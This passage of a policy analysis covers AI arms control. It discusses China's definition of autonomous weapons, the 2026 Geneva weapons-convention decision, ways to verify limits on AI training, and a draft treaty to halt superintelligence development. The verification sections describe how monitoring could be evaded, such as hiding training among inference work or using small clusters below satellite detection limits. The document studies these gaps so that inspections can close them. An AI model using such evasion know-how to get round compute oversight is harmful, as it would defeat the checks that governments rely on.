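Its purpose, however, is to get more of these weapons into use quickly, and the senior reviews and tests will slow that down. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, which sets test standards under the directive, to 46 people, about half its previous size. If fewer testers have to handle more new weapons, the Pentagon will have to test each weapon less, wait longer or grant more waivers. Congress could approve the command on the condition that the Pentagon has enough testers and regularly reports its waivers.

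### How little China's definition covers

China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is so narrow that it excludes almost anything an army would want. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics:

| Characteristic | A weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | A drone that only jams radios |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task | A drone whose operator chooses the search area and can redirect it |
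| Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone with a working recall signal |
| It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets | A drone that attacks only tanks |
| It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

Outside analysts generally read the list as requiring all five characteristics, so a weapon that lacks any one of them is not covered by the definition. For example, the definition would not cover a drone swarm that chose its own human targets if an officer could recall it. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and no sensible commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so a ban on this basis would require China to give up very little.

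China's proposal also describes acceptable autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. A drone that keeps hunting tanks after losing its radio link isn't acceptable by this standard, because nobody can suspend it, but it doesn't meet the definition of an unacceptable weapon either. The proposal leaves a large class of weapons between the two categories, and jamming encourages armies to build them.

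American and Chinese officials could therefore both endorse human control of weapons but mean different things by it. Bessent said that under the Trump–Xi understanding humans would be involved in military decisions, but that does not resolve the difference.

### The Geneva decision

A UN conference in Geneva decided on 21 November 2026 that an expert group should draft international rules on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

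Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement at once. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported this or were open to it. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and also raised procedural objections. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail, from the point of view of an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By about 2 a.m., supporters of binding rules had given up a firm commitment to a treaty and proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly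 objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The result gives the experts a deadline and a text to produce, but a country that dislikes the text can still block it in the expert group or later block its adoption as a binding protocol.

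GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This definition is far broader than China's and close to the American one. It would probably cover automatic defences that many armies already use, so the rules would have to distinguish between permitted and prohibited uses.

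Some delegations also complained that the draft had dropped earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Washington could accept rules on these points with little military disadvantage, because its own directive already requires American weapons to be reliable and their AI to be traceable. If it resists them anyway, it probably objects to being bound by an international rule, whatever the rule requires.

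Løvold thinks countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting treaty, although the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up its own mines.

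## Checking a rival's restraint without exposing secrets

When Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty, they knew that Russia still had mines. The United States and China would each find it much harder to tell whether the other was keeping a promise to limit AI development. Even if both wanted AI to stay under human control, they could still refuse to sign an agreement, because a country that held back while its rival secretly went ahead would lose ground without making the world much safer.

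Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, but the evidence may be something a country wants to hide. To prove that a training run was harmless, a company might have to show a foreign inspector the code and data that give its models an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

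Checks must also leave time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding new models for too long can make pacing collapse. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the time to respond shrinks as the pause continues. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work as soon as the pause began, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six, because both countries keep installing chips. Deterring a secret advance therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

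The figures are illustrative, and the cost excludes any harm from exposed secrets. Still, they suggest that a pause of many years would need very cheap monitoring or a limit on new chips.

### What each side could check

A country can use satellites and informants without its rival's permission, but it needs consent to send inspectors. Some other methods require new hardware.

| Method | Status | What it shows | What it misses | What it exposes |
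|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales and locations | Sales records exist; secure location checks inside chips are proposed | Who bought chips and where they should be | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Customers and total computing power |
| Satellites and electricity records | In use | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Little beyond a site's size and position |
| Checking training runs | Mostly proposed | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Work on undeclared chips | Code, data and model design, unless the method conceals them |
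| Inspectors on site | Could start at once with the host's consent | Number of chips and how they are connected | Undeclared sites | Layout and security of the site |
| Embedded evaluators | In use at some American companies | Unreleased models and safety practices | Whatever the host conceals | Abilities of future models, and research plans |
| Whistleblowers | Protected international channels are proposed | Secret projects | Projects with few or frightened staff | Anything the person knows |

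Most proposals start with chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised ones and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Governments struggle with simpler checks too. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a small budget and outdated technology were holding back the US agency that enforces chip export controls in July 2026.

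Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One automated search they cite found every site in its sample above that size and missed every site below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records reveal large, steady loads, but cryptocurrency mines and smelters also have these.

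Finer power measurements could show what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls at a regular rate. In the model used by *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), this pattern appears in a site's total power use during training but not while the chips answer customers' requests. A cheat might hide bursts of training among those requests, and the recordings used in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include this trick. But sensitive instruments can also pick up secrets. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites research on inferring a model's architecture from the electromagnetic signals that chips give off.

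Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a random sample of its recorded steps. If a developer had falsified 5% of the steps and inspectors repeated 60, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But they would need the developer's code and data. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running privacy-preserving computations in a data centre that both sides have verified, so that inspectors could learn whether the records were true without seeing what was in them. According to the report, such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

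Checks by people need less new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but warns that models kept secret inside a company are harder to monitor than public ones. Evaluators working inside the company can help monitor secret models. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had let in six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Letting in a rival government's staff would be a far bigger concession. Even with access, evaluators could miss a danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, notes in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

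Whistleblowers are most useful against large secret projects. If each of 200 people on a project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With ten people, the chance would be below 10%. A government could lower everyone's willingness at once by threatening their families, so any international reporting channel would need to offer asylum.

### The November 2025 treaty proposal

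Four researchers at MIRI combined most of these methods in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop AI from advancing further, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. Lifland counts it among the deals the United States should try to negotiate.

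The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
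| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping computing power above that of 16 H100s together | Allowed only in a declared, monitored site |

The ban would start at about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Sixteen H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the chip rule by accident.

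Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and register them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and monitor their use there. They would do much of this in person at first, since Scher and colleagues expect that chips that can monitor themselves securely are still two to five years away. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country under suspicion would have to open a site within 24 hours of an approved request, up to 20 times a year.

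An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement. Violators would usually face sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, and the others would promise not to retaliate. This would turn deterrence by sabotage into a treaty right. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only if it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters.

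### Where the treaty could fail

The rule for surprise inspections is weak because the council must approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. A veto would look suspicious, but it would not show what was at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

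Hidden sites are a problem even if nobody uses a veto. By the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours, and the 100 that fit in a container would need less than four months. The resulting model would be well behind today's frontier, so one violation would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Such violations would become more dangerous as training methods improved.

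Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 H100s could do in 27 days what previously took them two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate, so monitoring many of them might be feasible. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without being noticed.

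Part of the proposal is also out of date. It let inspectors concentrate on training because, in August 2025, running existing models was not expected to bring superintelligence much closer. Since then, as Amodei has written, AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. Inspectors would now need to know what finished models were working on, which is harder to check and could expose customers' private requests.

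The treaty would also give a country the power to attack another's data centres on what it considered credible evidence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Since the United States and China would each have a veto, the council could probably never condemn either of them, while smaller countries would have no such protection. Governments would also gain a new reason to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good argument against an unrestricted race, but an agreement limited to very large training runs would require much less surveillance. Better algorithms would undermine such an agreement sooner, however.

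The exit rule would be hard to enforce against a great power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites America's withdrawal from a treaty on missile defence and Russia's 2023 suspension of the New START nuclear treaty. Neither country gave up its weapons when it did so.

### What made nuclear weapons countable

Nuclear rivals have long had to prove their restraint to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear age for AI. Many scholars in the review doubt that governments could simply copy a nuclear institution, but governments can still learn from how inspectors counted weapons.

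Nuclear arms treaties let rivals check each other's weapons without learning how to build them, by counting objects that were large, expensive and few. Satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, so each side could count warheads by counting missiles. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on selected missiles while covers hid their design. Under the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former missile factories but could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left.

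Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the missiles and nuclear material that arms inspectors count, because they are physical and come from a few suppliers. But they give off no radiation, and the same chip can train a dangerous model or run a translation app. A better algorithm can also make chips more dangerous after inspectors have counted them, which doesn't happen with missiles. And once a thief copies a model's weights, it no longer matters how closely inspectors watched the chips that trained it. Internal research is even harder to count, because a new training method may exist only in a few people's notes.

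*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful. It finds that the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI development could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, but only if governments prepare. They would need secure, affordable methods that protect private information, and many of these methods are still being researched.

Good inspection also needs political support. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could see a freeze on AI the same way as long as the United States has far more computing power. Once an agreement is in force, finding a violation does not stop it. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing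 Russia of cheating, and Russia kept its missiles.

The 1963 nuclear test ban may be a better model for a first AI agreement. It left out underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them. The United States and China could likewise start with an agreement that covers only training at sites large enough for satellites to find. It would miss smaller projects, but training frontier models currently requires much larger sites.

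### Steps that need less trust

Scher and colleagues also describe how two governments might work up to a full treaty. They could begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later, they would notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms.

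The proposed US–China incident channel would be even less intrusive, since no inspector would have to visit and the sender would decide what to disclose. That discretion would also make the channel a poor check on compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American proposal excluded chip export controls, which let officials talk about warnings without first settling their dispute over chips.

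Shared safety research could do more to reduce the danger itself. In Gan's example, a verified commitment by both countries to do more safety research keeps the pause worthwhile for about 25 months instead of 19. But some safety methods reveal much more than others. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm reveals almost nothing about what its models can do. A test for dangerous hacking reveals more, because its difficulty suggests what the sender's own models are close to being able to do, and the recipient could use it to train a model to hack better. Even explaining how to fix a jailbreak reveals an attack that may still work on older models.

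Safety methods can also make AI more useful. Training models on human feedback, which began partly as safety research, helped turn them into popular chatbots. A government might hesitate to share a technique that made a rival's military AI more dependable, even though it would also make the rival less likely to lose control of that AI.

Nuclear powers faced a similar choice over whether to share safety technology. Hatz describes a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. For example, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a warhead makes everyone safer, but explaining how the lock works could reveal how the warhead is built.

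Joint research on verification might be easier, because neither side would have to reveal its best models. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could make more cooperation possible on risks that cross borders. For example, engineers from both countries could together build the device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides could trust. They could then try to cheat it, using an open-weight model that both sides can already download.
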